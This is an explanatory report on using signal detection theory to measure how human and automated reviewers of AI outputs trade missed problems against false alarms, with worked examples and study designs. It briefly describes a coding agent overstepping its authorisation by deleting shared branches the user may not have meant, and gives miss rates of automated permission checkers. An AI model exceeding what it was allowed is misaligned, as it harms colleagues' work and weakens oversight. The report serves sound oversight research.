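# How time pressure and trust change what human reviewers of AI outputs miss and what they wrongly flag

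## What does a reviewer of AI outputs decide, and what is a threshold?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, measure its success by whether harm from the system becomes rarer and less severe. In much of the daily work, a reviewer repeatedly decides, on incomplete evidence, whether to object to an AI output or let it through. Reviewers miss bad outputs and wrongly flag good ones, and hurry, trust in the system and long runs of harmless outputs can all affect which mistake they make. Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty that dates from the 1940s and 1950s and was used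 early on in radar. It separates two things that a simple count of mistakes combines: how well the reviewer can tell bad outputs from good ones, and how much evidence the reviewer wants before objecting.

### One command, four results

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a developer's machine. Many ask the developer for permission before running a risky command. Anthropic makes the coding agent Claude Code, and the company's engineering account *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a typical case adapted from its incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete them. That deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine.

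The developer can approve or refuse that command. They know what the request meant, but may not notice that the pattern reaches the shared server, and the screen doesn't show whether a colleague still needs one of the branches. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, concludes from earlier research that a permission prompt does not ensure that people understand the request or assess its consequences.

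The command is a problem if it is harmful or wrong and someone ought to stop it. Otherwise it is sound. In either case, the developer can flag it (refuse) or pass it (approve), so there are four possible results.

| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is a problem** | Hit: the deletion does not run | Missed problem (false negative): the branches are gone |
| **Output is sound** | False alarm (false positive): the agent has to ask again or find another way | Correct pass: the work goes on |

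*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a proposal for testing how well people work with AI, also counts it as a false alarm when someone delays or cancels an action that breaks no written rule. It recommends that they instead raise the matter with the person whose decision it is.

Two proportions summarise the table. The hit rate is the share of problems the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs the reviewer flags. The other two cells follow by subtraction. For example, a reviewer with a hit rate of 80% misses 20% of problems.

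### The threshold as a cut through overlapping evidence

In signal detection theory, each output gives the reviewer an overall impression of how wrong it looks, which can be placed on a line from "entirely routine" to "plainly dangerous". Sound outputs cluster towards the routine end, though some look alarming, such as a command to wipe a test server when the developer really does want it wiped. Problems cluster further up, though some look harmless. Anthropic's engineers describe the overeager agent as hard to catch because its actions resemble reasonable problem-solving but go beyond what the user authorised. On a graph, the impressions form two overlapping bell-shaped curves, one for sound outputs and one for problems, and an impression in the overlap could have come from either kind of output.

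The reviewer still has to decide, so they flag outputs that fall above some point on the line, called the threshold, or the criterion in the technical literature. The share of the area under the problem curve that lies above the threshold is the hit rate, and the same share for the sound curve is the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who moves the threshold up, demanding stronger evidence, flags fewer sound outputs but also fewer problems. Moving it down does the reverse. As long as the curves overlap, no threshold eliminates both misses and false alarms.

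To reduce both misses and wrong flags, the two curves must be further apart. The distance between them is the reviewer's sensitivity, which better information can increase. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested automated checkers that approve or block an agent's commands in the developer's place. When the researchers added authorisation rules that the users' requests had left out, the miss rates for 132 actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Lowering the threshold alone would have reduced misses but blocked more legitimate actions.

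The bell curves are an assumption. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies the same model to human labellers deciding whether posts break a platform's rules, and points out that the model estimates the threshold wrongly if the evidence has three peaks. A queue that mixes glaring violations with very subtle ones could plausibly produce three peaks.

### Sensitivity and threshold from two rates

With curves of equal width, two short formulas recover both quantities from the observed rates:

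d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here d′ (read "d-prime") is sensitivity and c is the threshold. The function z turns a proportion p into the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a proportion p of the curve's area to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1, and any spreadsheet can calculate these values.

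The formulas for d′ and c follow from the picture. If the sound curve is centred at 0, the problem curve at d′, and the cut is at t, then the share of sound outputs above the cut has a z-value of −t, and the share of problems above it has a z-value of d′ − t. Subtracting the first z-value from the second gives d′. Averaging them and changing the sign gives c = t − d′/2, which is the distance of the cut from the midpoint between the curves. When c is zero, the cut is at the midpoint. A positive c means the reviewer needs more evidence than that to object, and a negative c means the reviewer objects on less.

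Suppose reviewer A sees 100 problems and 100 sound commands, and flags 90 of the problems and 30 of the sound commands. The z-values are z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.30) = −0.52, so d′ = 1.28 − (−0.52) = 1.80 and c = −½ (1.28 − 0.52) = −0.38. Reviewer B sees the same queue and flags 70 problems and 10 sound commands. B's z-values are 0.52 and −1.28, so d′ is again 1.80, but c is +0.38.

Both reviewers decide 160 of 200 cases correctly, so both have an accuracy of 80%. But A misses 10 problems and raises 30 false alarms, while B misses 30 problems and raises 10 false alarms. Their accuracy is equal only because half the cases are problems. If only 10 commands in 1,000 were problems (a base rate of 1%), A would score about 70% and B about 90% with the same rates of misses and false alarms, and a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would score 99%.

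A and B are two points on one curve. The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots every pair of hit rate and false-alarm rate that a given sensitivity allows as the threshold moves. For d′ = 1.80 it runs through these points:

| Threshold (c) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 97% | 54% |
| −0.38 (reviewer A) | 90% | 30% |
| 0 | 82% | 18% |
| +0.38 (reviewer B) | 70% | 10% |
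| +1.00 | 46% | 3% |

A reviewer who cannot tell problems from sound outputs at all has a d′ of 0, and the curve is a straight diagonal on which the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate. As d′ grows, the curve bends towards the corner where the reviewer flags every problem and nothing else. The best point on the curve depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common problems are.

In real data, a shift along the curve often comes with a move to a better curve. Anthropic built a two-stage automated checker to stand in for the approving developer. The fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let 6.6% of dangerous ones through. With a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first one blocks, the checker blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but let 17% of dangerous ones through. The formulas give a rise in c from about −0.07 to 0.85, but d′ also rises, from roughly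 2.9 to 3.6, so a higher threshold alone doesn't explain the change. The rise in d′ is less certain than the rise in c because the hit rates are based on only 52 dangerous actions.

It takes both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate to tell whether reviewers can't spot danger or can spot it but rarely act on it, and the two problems need different remedies. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled study in which the testing firm replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 refused it, a hit rate of 13.6%. The company gives no false-alarm rate for those testers. If they had also refused 13.6% of harmless prompts, their d′ would be zero and their refusals would be worthless as a safeguard. If they had refused only 1%, d′ would be about 1.2 and c about 1.7, which would mean they had some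 ability to spot danger but very rarely acted on it.

### Human oversight as error detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory to analyse human oversight. They argue that laws and guidelines call for *effective* oversight, which reliably reduces the risks of using a system. Those risks come largely from the system's errors, so an overseer who cannot reliably detect errors cannot be effective. Researchers can use the theory to examine whether a factor that might help or hinder oversight changes sensitivity or what they call response bias, the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence. The paper sorts these factors into features of the task, the system and the person. It is a conceptual paper that mainly offers a way to organise experiments, not experimental findings.

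They use "error" to mean both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Inaccuracy fits the theory easily because an output can usually be compared with a fact, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. To judge unfairness, the analyst must first choose a standard, and people disagree about which one is right.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, retell a hiring example from Langer and his co-authors. The maker of a system that selects job candidates sets a rule that every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system invites three women and four men. The rates are 0.30 and 0.40, so the ratio is 75% and the output is unfair by the maker's rule. The employer may still judge the process fair, which is not unreasonable when the gap is a single person. Neither view would bind a court applying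 EU non-discrimination law, since judges applying that law have relied more on context than on statistics.

A reviewer who flags the selection scores a hit under the maker's rule and a false alarm under the employer's judgement, so the same behaviour yields different values of d′ and c depending on who defines the problem. The analyst cannot avoid this by adopting every definition of fairness together, because no system can satisfy them all at once, as Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*. Unfairness between groups also tends to show only across many decisions, so a reviewer who sees one rejected application at a time may have no evidence of it, however carefully they read.

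Experiments on how people judge discrimination suggest that the observer's own standard also shifts. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) found that the amount of harm a discriminatory outcome caused had a small effect on observers' sensitivity and a large effect on their response bias. It traced the effect on response bias to how observers settled on a fair standard for the decision. Observers who seem to have lowered their threshold for objecting may therefore have changed their idea of what counts as a problem. This ambiguity is much smaller when the problem is an inaccurate output.

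Detection is also only part of a reviewer's job. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer needs the power to change what happens, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Even a reviewer with an excellent d′ can't protect anyone if the stop button doesn't work. Signal detection theory mainly covers the reviewer's knowledge and willingness to act on it.

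### Judging an output, and judging a case with AI advice

The developer with the delete command judges the AI's output itself. A radiologist who reads a head scan with an AI's haemorrhage score beside it decides whether the patient is bleeding, and the score is one more piece of evidence that may be wrong. Gaube and colleagues put this radiologist in the "task layer", working with the AI, and a senior colleague who audits the results in an "oversight layer" above it. Researchers use signal detection theory in both situations, and it is easy to apply a number from one to the other without noticing.

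Some experiments study the developer's kind of task. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two in which participants checked information that an AI had extracted. How well they detected errors depended on both the information they received beforehand and how it was presented during the task. Most experiments, however, use tasks like the radiologist's.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ reliably between the groups, but participants who received a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than those working without AI. Their threshold, c, was lower by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on the design. Participants who had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation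 showed no reliable shift in threshold.

The signal in the experiment was the theme, not the AI's mistake. People who accepted a theme missed the AI's mistake if the AI had wrongly announced the theme, but caught it if the AI had wrongly denied the theme. A single c for themes therefore doesn't measure how readily people contradict the AI, so the change doesn't show that they became laxer towards it.

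*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) describes how the best possible decision-maker works with an automated alarm. This person uses a low threshold for declaring a signal when the system has raised the alarm and a high one when it hasn't. In both situations, the person wants more evidence before contradicting the system. But because the two thresholds for declaring a signal move in opposite directions, an average over all cases can hide this effect completely.

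Such experiments can be recoded as output review, with wrong advice as the problem, following the advice as a pass, and overriding it as a flag. The hit rate is then the share of wrong advice that people override, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right advice that they override. *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article for general readers, imagines a diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases, checked by doctors who are right in 80%. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses and the doctors' mistakes are independent of the system's. In 100 cases, a doctor will then disagree with 8 of the 10 wrong diagnoses and 18 of the 90 right ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.7, a sensitivity nearly as good as that of reviewers A and B above. But a doctor who overrides the system at every disagreement ends up with 80 correct diagnoses, compared with 90 for the system alone, because the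 doctor's threshold for intervening is too low for such an accurate system.

After recoding, the direction of an effect is most likely to carry over. If hurry makes people override less advice, both correct and incorrect, it is reasonable to expect hurried reviewers to flag fewer outputs of both kinds. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over, because reviewers' sensitivity may differ between settings. A radiologist can diagnose from the scan without the AI, whereas a developer may know little about a command beyond what the agent displays. Agreement is also harder to interpret in advice experiments, since a participant who gives the AI's answer may have deferred to it or reached it independently. The AI in Benk and Miller's experiment was also wrong 30% of the time, far more often than one would expect of routine permission prompts.

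### Which way the words point

The terms of signal detection change meaning depending on what a study treats as the signal. For Benk and Miller, a "liberal" participant accepts a theme on little evidence. In *Mistrust and negative self‐esteem*, a psychological study of paranoia, the signal is a trustworthy face, so a false alarm means trusting someone untrustworthy, which in the review of AI outputs would correspond to a missed problem. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* uses "hit" and "false alarm" for the warnings of a pill-checking machine, not the pharmacist's own decisions, and calls the machine liberal when it warns readily. "Liberal" can thus describe a credulous person or a machine that warns readily, and the meaning of "conservative" varies in the same way. "False positive" is also ambiguous, because a positive may be a disease, a theme,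 a trustworthy face or an error by the AI.

From here on, the signal is a problem in the AI output, and hits and false alarms are the human reviewer's unless the text names a machine. A reviewer with a higher threshold (a larger c) flags fewer outputs, raises fewer false alarms and misses more problems. This report restates results from studies with a different signal in these terms, and doesn't use "liberal" or "conservative".

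## Where should the threshold sit?

Reviewers A and B made the same number of mistakes, 40 in 200, but A raised more false alarms and B missed more problems. Which reviewer is better depends on how common problems are and how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. Signal detection theory gives a single best threshold based on those two facts and the reviewer's sensitivity.

The best threshold depends on the goal. In *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) warn against calling any threshold optimal without naming what it optimises, since the threshold that produces the most correct decisions may not earn the most reward. The goal here is to minimise the expected total harm from mistakes.

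### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Take a single output and the impression it makes on the reviewer. Flagging it costs something only if it is sound, and passing it costs something only if it is a problem. So flagging is the cheaper choice when

P(problem, given the evidence) × cost of a miss > P(sound, given the evidence) × cost of a false alarm.

Bayes' rule splits the odds that the output is a problem into two factors. One is the odds before anyone looked, p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often problems give this impression than sound outputs do. On the graph of two bell curves, it is the height of the problem curve divided by the height of the sound curve at that point. Putting both factors into the inequality and rearranging gives the rule: flag when the likelihood ratio exceeds

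β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

The first bracket is the odds against a problem. If there are 99 sound outputs for every problem, an impression has to be 99 times as likely to come from a problem as from a sound output before the two are equally probable. The second bracket is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. Because the brackets multiply, the rarity of problems can be offset if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

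With bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a distance x above the midpoint is e raised to the power d′x. Setting that equal to β* and taking logarithms turns the rule into a position on the evidence line:

c* = ln β* / d′.

When β* is 1, the best threshold is at the midpoint. If a miss becomes twice as harmful, c* falls by ln 2/d′, or about 0.35 for a reviewer with a d′ of 2. The formula for c* requires curves of equal width, though the likelihood-ratio rule holds for curves of any shape. The review *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) reports that in detection experiments, the signal usually produces more varied impressions than its absence does. The same could easily be true of problems in AI outputs, which can go wrong in many ways.

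Correct decisions can have a value too. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the fuller form for people who check AI work:

β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)].

The threshold depends on the difference in value between judging each kind of output correctly and judging it incorrectly. An analyst must therefore avoid counting the same consequence twice, for example by treating deleted branches as the harm of a miss and rescued branches as the benefit of a hit. Maniscalco and colleagues add that both differences must be positive. If the stop button doesn't work, flagging a problem changes nothing, so a hit is worth no more than a miss and there is no reason to set a threshold.

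The rule can also be written as a probability cut-off. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a way to sort the alerts that reach a company's security team. It escalates an alert when the probability of a real threat reaches the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a missed threat. This replaces the usual cut-off of 50%, which is right only if both mistakes are equally bad. The probability already accounts for the base rate.

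### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are problems. The reviewer's d′ is 2, and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Then β* = 99/50 = 1.98 and c* = (ln 1.98)/2 = 0.34. At that threshold, the hit rate is 74% and the false-alarm rate is 9%. The reviewer catches about 74 of the 100 problems and wrongly flags about 890 of the 9,900 sound outputs, so fewer than one in twelve flags is correct.

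No other threshold does better at this level of sensitivity, although the results look poor. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the mistakes add up to about 2,170 units, compared with 5,000 for passing everything unread. Most flags are wrong because sound outputs outnumber problems so heavily that 9% of the sound outputs is far more than 74% of the problems. Under the probability version of the rule, an output should be flagged once it has a 1 in 51 chance of being a problem, so the weakest justified flags will be wrong 50 times out of 51.

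The next table shows how the best threshold moves when the costs or the base rate change, still with 10,000 outputs and a d′ of 2.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | c* | Problems caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 10 of 100 | 5 | 67% |
| 1% | 10 | 1.15 | 44 of 100 | 158 | 22% |
| **1%** | **50** | **0.34** | **74 of 100** | **890** | **8%** |
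| 1% | 500 | −0.81 | 96 of 100 | 4,200 | 2% |
| 10% | 50 | −0.86 | 968 of 1,000 | 3,990 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.50 | 3 of 10 | 62 | 5% |

When a missed problem and a wrong flag are equally bad, the best threshold is the one that produces the most correct decisions. In the table, that threshold also produces the most reliable flags, but reviewers who use it miss 90 of 100 problems. A manager who judges reviewers by how many of their flags are right pushes them towards that threshold.

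The best threshold also depends on the reviewer's sensitivity. With the original costs and base rate, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 instead of 2 catches only 43 problems at their best threshold and raises about 1,170 false alarms. With a d′ of 3, they catch 90 and raise about 420. A reviewer who can barely tell problems from sound outputs has to rely more on the base rate, so their best threshold is further from the midpoint.

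### A high miss rate can be the right one

A high miss rate doesn't by itself prove that a reviewer was careless. In the last row of the table, even an ideal reviewer misses seven problems in ten. Moving the threshold down to the midpoint would catch about five of those seven but add some 1,500 false alarms. That is nearly 300 for each extra problem caught, while a miss is only as bad as 50 false alarms.

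The same reasoning applies to the paid testers in Anthropic's study, who refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their permission prompts. If they also refused 1% of harmless ones, they were using a β of about 8. With one dangerous command in every 1,000, that would be the right setting if approving a dangerous command were roughly 120 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If it is 10,000 times as bad, they refused far too few commands. Deciding whether they refused enough requires a false-alarm rate, a base rate and a judgment of how much worse one error is than the other. The base rate must also be accurate, and a reviewer who thinks the AI is better than it is will use one that is too low.

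### Where people actually put it

In laboratory experiments, people move their thresholds in the right direction but usually not far enough. A typical experiment makes one of two stimuli more common, or pays more for identifying it correctly, and compares participants' thresholds with the calculated optimum. Rahnev and Denison found this shortfall in most of the studies they reviewed. It tends to grow as base rates and payoffs become more extreme, and it is usually larger for payoffs than for base rates, although one classic study found the reverse. In a few conditions people moved too far.

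Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, ran a version of this experiment online with 319 people. Participants saw two squares of dots for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and one with 85, and chose the one with more dots. In some blocks, a cue could indicate that one side was three times as likely to be correct, and in others, that a correct answer would earn three points on one side and one point on the other. With either cue, β* for choosing the less favoured side is 3. When the cue came first and favoured the left, the median threshold for choosing the right was 0.58 with the likelihood cue, against an optimum of 0.76, and 0.19 with the points cue, against an optimum of 0.69. The likelihood cue was correct on 66% of trials, not the 75% it implied, but participants got no feedback on their answers, so it is fair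 to judge their thresholds against the odds they were told.

These participants made about three quarters of the ideal adjustment for the base rate and about a quarter of the ideal adjustment for the payoff. When people review AI outputs, this mismatch could matter more than either shortfall alone. In the running example, the rarity of problems raises the best threshold by 2.30 and the harm from misses lowers it by 1.96, so the optimum of 0.34 is a small difference between two large adjustments. A reviewer who made three quarters of the upward adjustment and a quarter of the downward one would set the threshold at 1.23 and catch 41 problems instead of 74. This is only an illustration, because the dot task used ratios of 3 to 1 and never asked anyone to weigh base rate against payoff. But it shows that when problems are rare and serious, reviewers who adjust too little for both may well flag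 too little rather than too much.

Why people fall short is unsettled. One explanation is that the penalty for a small error is hard to notice. In the running example, a threshold of 0.17, half the proper shift, produces a loss only 2% greater than the optimum. Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, first measured how each participant distorted probabilities and sums of money when choosing between lotteries. In a visual detection task, the same people's thresholds were not close to the optimum even after allowing for those distortions. The best predictor of their thresholds was how steeply the gains seemed to rise at the midpoint, as if people shifted their threshold further when the first step away from the midpoint looked more worthwhile.

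Moving the threshold only halfway to the optimum can be worse than having no reviewer, though. With a base rate of 0.1%, it leads to a loss of about 600 units, compared with about 410 at the optimum and 500 for passing everything.

People may want to be right as well as to earn the reward, which would explain why payoffs shift their threshold less than base rates do. Rahnev and Denison mention another possible motive: some observers dislike false alarms more than misses because reporting something that isn't there can feel like lying. A reviewer who dislikes raising false alarms would have a similar reason not to flag a suspected error.

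People are also reluctant to ignore evidence, even when it is bad. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes memory tests in which participants could remember little or nothing, and one kind of error had serious consequences. They should have given the safe answer nearly every time. Yet they made the critical error at an average rate of at least 25%, even when they were admonished for it after each trial, and results were similar when the error carried a personal financial penalty. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* likewise found that, in a visual task, thresholds fell further short of the optimum as the evidence became weaker, to the same degree in both groups of participants. A reviewer who doesn't understand an output is in a similar position. It would be best to rely on the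 base rate and the stakes, but people tend to keep judging by whatever impression they have.

Part of the difficulty may come from having to apply a threshold case by case. *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* compared two versions of a task, one in which observers chose between two categories and one in which they set the threshold directly. Observers adjusted too little in both versions as the base rate changed, but they came closer to the right adjustment when they set the threshold. Queues that mix different kinds of cases may make things worse. Rahnev and Denison describe experiments in which stimuli that called for different thresholds appeared together, and observers seemed to settle on one compromise that suited neither kind, although later work has questioned how well such experiments can locate a threshold. A reviewer who sees payment instructions and spelling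 corrections in the same queue might also apply one compromise threshold to both.

Raising all rewards and penalties together is also an unreliable remedy. Tripling them leaves β* unchanged, because it depends on their ratio, not their size. But in experiments, larger sums made people report more targets, so a general appeal to "take this seriously" could lower reviewers' thresholds even if they weren't too high.

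### Whose costs count?

Someone must decide whose losses count before a formula can find the threshold that minimises them. When the coding agent asks to delete old branches, the developer who refuses bears the delay, but if the developer approves and a branch was still in use, a colleague loses the work. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, as Langer, Lazar and Baum quote it, oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Those risks fall mostly on people other than the reviewer.

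Suppose that society counts a miss as 50 false alarms, but the reviewer feels it as only 5, because the harm falls on other people and the reviewer rarely faces the consequences. With a base rate of 1% and a d′ of 2, the reviewer's own best threshold is 1.49. At that threshold they catch 31 problems instead of 74, and society's total loss, measured in false alarms, rises from about 2,170 to about 3,510. The reviewer has chosen correctly given how they weigh the errors, so more training in spotting problems would not remove the conflict. Their threshold is also almost exactly what society would want if problems were ten times rarer. An observer who sees only the threshold therefore can't tell whether the reviewer cares too little about harm or is responding sensibly to a very reliable system.

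Private incentives can push the other way too. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who answers a question, sees an AI's recommendation and may switch to it. The worker will be right most often if they switch whenever their confidence in their own answer is lower than the AI's accuracy. If colleagues or bosses think less of people who visibly rely on AI, the worker will switch less often. With an AI that is right 80% of the time and a penalty equivalent to ten percentage points of accuracy, someone who is 75% sure keeps their own answer, although the AI's is more likely to be right. The equivalent for a reviewer is objecting to sound outputs to look independent.

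Employers determine many of these personal consequences for reviewers by what they measure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that a test that scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, and that scoring speed rewards people who pass on the AI's work without reading it. If a workplace counts outputs cleared per hour, every false alarm lowers the reviewer's count, but a miss that nobody discovers probably has no consequence for the reviewer.

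The law doesn't set the threshold. Article 14 identifies the harms to prevent, but not how much needless delay is acceptable in preventing them. If minimising risk is taken literally, false alarms carry no weight, so β* falls to zero and the reviewer should flag everything, which makes the AI system useless. Somebody has to decide how much weight false alarms get, and if the organisation doesn't, each reviewer will decide privately. *Removable Defects* (2026), a theoretical paper on when an AI system should escalate a decision instead of acting, calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". It argues that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes change. Instructions to human reviewers should be adjustable too, and a rule written for a test server shouldn't be applied in a hospital without being reconsidered.

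### When nobody can agree on the costs

Many harms are hard to quantify. In *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, Locke and Robinson (2021) describe a doctor who must weigh the stress and expense of a wrong cancer diagnosis against the danger of telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy. They accept that the doctor usually can't calculate this trade-off, and suggest only that it makes sense to lean towards a positive diagnosis when the case is ambiguous.

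Another way to set the threshold is to choose the highest miss rate that the people affected will accept, then raise the threshold to that limit to minimize false alarms. Airport security and breast screening have roughly this goal. Rahnev and Denison describe them as tasks that require a very low miss rate however long the search takes, and report that even trained screeners and doctors miss too much by that standard.

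With a d′ of 2 and a base rate of 1%, a maximum miss rate of 5% puts the threshold at −0.64 and produces about 3,580 false alarms in 10,000 outputs. Raising the maximum to 10% reduces the false alarms to about 2,340. People who can't agree on how much weight to give a harm may agree on whether they can staff that much checking. Improving the reviewer's d′ to 3 would cut the false alarms under the 5% limit to about 870, so the organisation has a direct reason to pay for better evidence.

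A limit on misses implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The 5% limit is the best policy only if a miss is about 360 times as bad. If problems became ten times rarer and the limit stayed the same, the implied ratio would be about 3,600, and reviewers would raise nearly as many false alarms to catch a tenth as many problems. It is therefore worth calculating this ratio and asking whether anyone would defend it, and doing so again when the AI system changes.

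The limit also needs checking, which takes a lot of data. A reviewer would have to catch all 59 of 59 known problems to show with 95% confidence that their miss rate is below 5%. If 1% of outputs have problems, it takes about 5,900 outputs to get 59 of them, and in ordinary work nobody knows which outputs those are.

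## How can a shifted threshold be told apart from weaker detection?

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of problems without time pressure and 60% with it. Either a higher threshold for flagging or lower sensitivity could explain the fall, and we can't tell which from the hit rate alone. In the table below, unhurried reviewers wrongly flag 20% of sound outputs, and the other rows show three possible false-alarm rates for hurried reviewers who catch 60% of problems.

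| Reviewers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Hurried, fewer false alarms | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| Hurried, more false alarms | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Hurried, false alarms unchanged | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |

If false alarms fall from 20% to 8%, the reviewers detect problems about as well as before but object less readily. If false alarms double to 40%, the loss comes entirely from weaker detection, and telling reviewers to object more often would mostly add false alarms.

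The case with unchanged false alarms is harder to interpret. Sensitivity has clearly fallen and c has risen by 0.29, but reviewers may be no more reluctant to object than before. When problems look more like sound outputs, the problem curve moves towards the sound curve, and the midpoint from which c is measured moves with it. Even if the threshold stays where it was relative to sound outputs, c rises by half the fall in d′. A reviewer who always followed the cost-minimising rule would also have a different c after losing sensitivity, since c* = ln β*/d′. So when d′ differs between two conditions, a change in c isn't enough to show a change in caution, and the analyst should report the false-alarm rates beside it.

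Before collecting data, researchers can predict the pattern each explanation would produce. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which used AI models as overseers, did this for long records of the steps behind a recommendation. Sensitivity (d′) should fall if such records make overseers gullible. If the records invite doubt, the threshold for flagging (c) should fall and false alarms should rise, but d′ would not necessarily change.

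### Running the test

Measuring both error rates requires outputs already known to be sound or flawed, which are rare in ordinary work. Researchers therefore plant problems, called seeded cases, in the queue among outputs they have checked and found sound.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, ran such a test with 12 experts with teaching experience. An AI system had scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The researchers altered some scores by at least two points. The experts saw each score with the AI's reasons and rated how much they agreed with the score from 1 to 5. Their instructions warned that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention planted errors. After screening, 26 planted errors and 80 sound scores remained. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the sound scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1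 and a c of about 0.7.

Researchers comparing two conditions, such as review with and without a deadline, should use the same cases in both and randomly assign which reviewers see each case under the deadline. Otherwise one condition may contain easier problems. If every sound output looks bland, even a very suspicious reviewer will raise few false alarms, so the sound outputs need as much thought as the problems. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors.

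A reviewer who catches every seeded problem has a hit rate of 100%, and z(1) is infinite. The log-linear correction avoids this by adding half a case to each count and one case to each total:

corrected hit rate = (hits + 0.5) / (problems + 1)

corrected false-alarm rate = (false alarms + 0.5) / (sound outputs + 1)

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) corrected both rates this way in a study where people judged whether their teammates were human or AI. The correction turns a perfect score on 10 problems into 95% (z = 1.69) and a perfect score on 100 problems into 99.5% (z = 2.58). Reviewers with more cases can therefore appear more sensitive, so each condition should contain the same number of cases.

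Another useful check is whether d′ stays the same when only the threshold should change. *Represented but misread* (2026) tried this with language models that judged whether a text was AI-written, telling them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were. The check is less conclusive with human reviewers, because people who expect more problems may also look more carefully.

Another design varies the strength of the evidence. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), also a study of language models, plots how often a model answers yes against the strength of the evidence. The slope of the curve stands in for sensitivity, and its crossing point for the threshold. A study of human reviewers could plant the same error in several sizes. A flatter curve under time pressure would indicate weaker detection, while a sideways move would indicate a shifted threshold.

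### How much can 40 planted problems show?

Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 40 seeded problems and wrongly flags 8 of 80 sound outputs. The hit rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86%. The corrected rates give a d′ of 1.91 (95% interval about 1.35 to 2.47) and a c of 0.30 (about 0.02 to 0.58). The interval for c is only just above zero, so these data barely show that the reviewer leans toward not flagging.

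Comparing two conditions is harder still, because both estimates are uncertain. With 40 problems and 80 sound outputs in each condition, the estimates of d′ would have to differ by about 0.8 before the interval for the difference excluded zero. Lowering that threshold to 0.3 would take about 280 problems and 560 sound outputs per condition, and a true difference of 0.3 would still go undetected about half the time. A result of "no significant change in sensitivity" from a few dozen cases is therefore very weak evidence that sensitivity stayed the same. Such a study should report the interval for the change in d′, so that readers can see how large a loss is compatible with the data.

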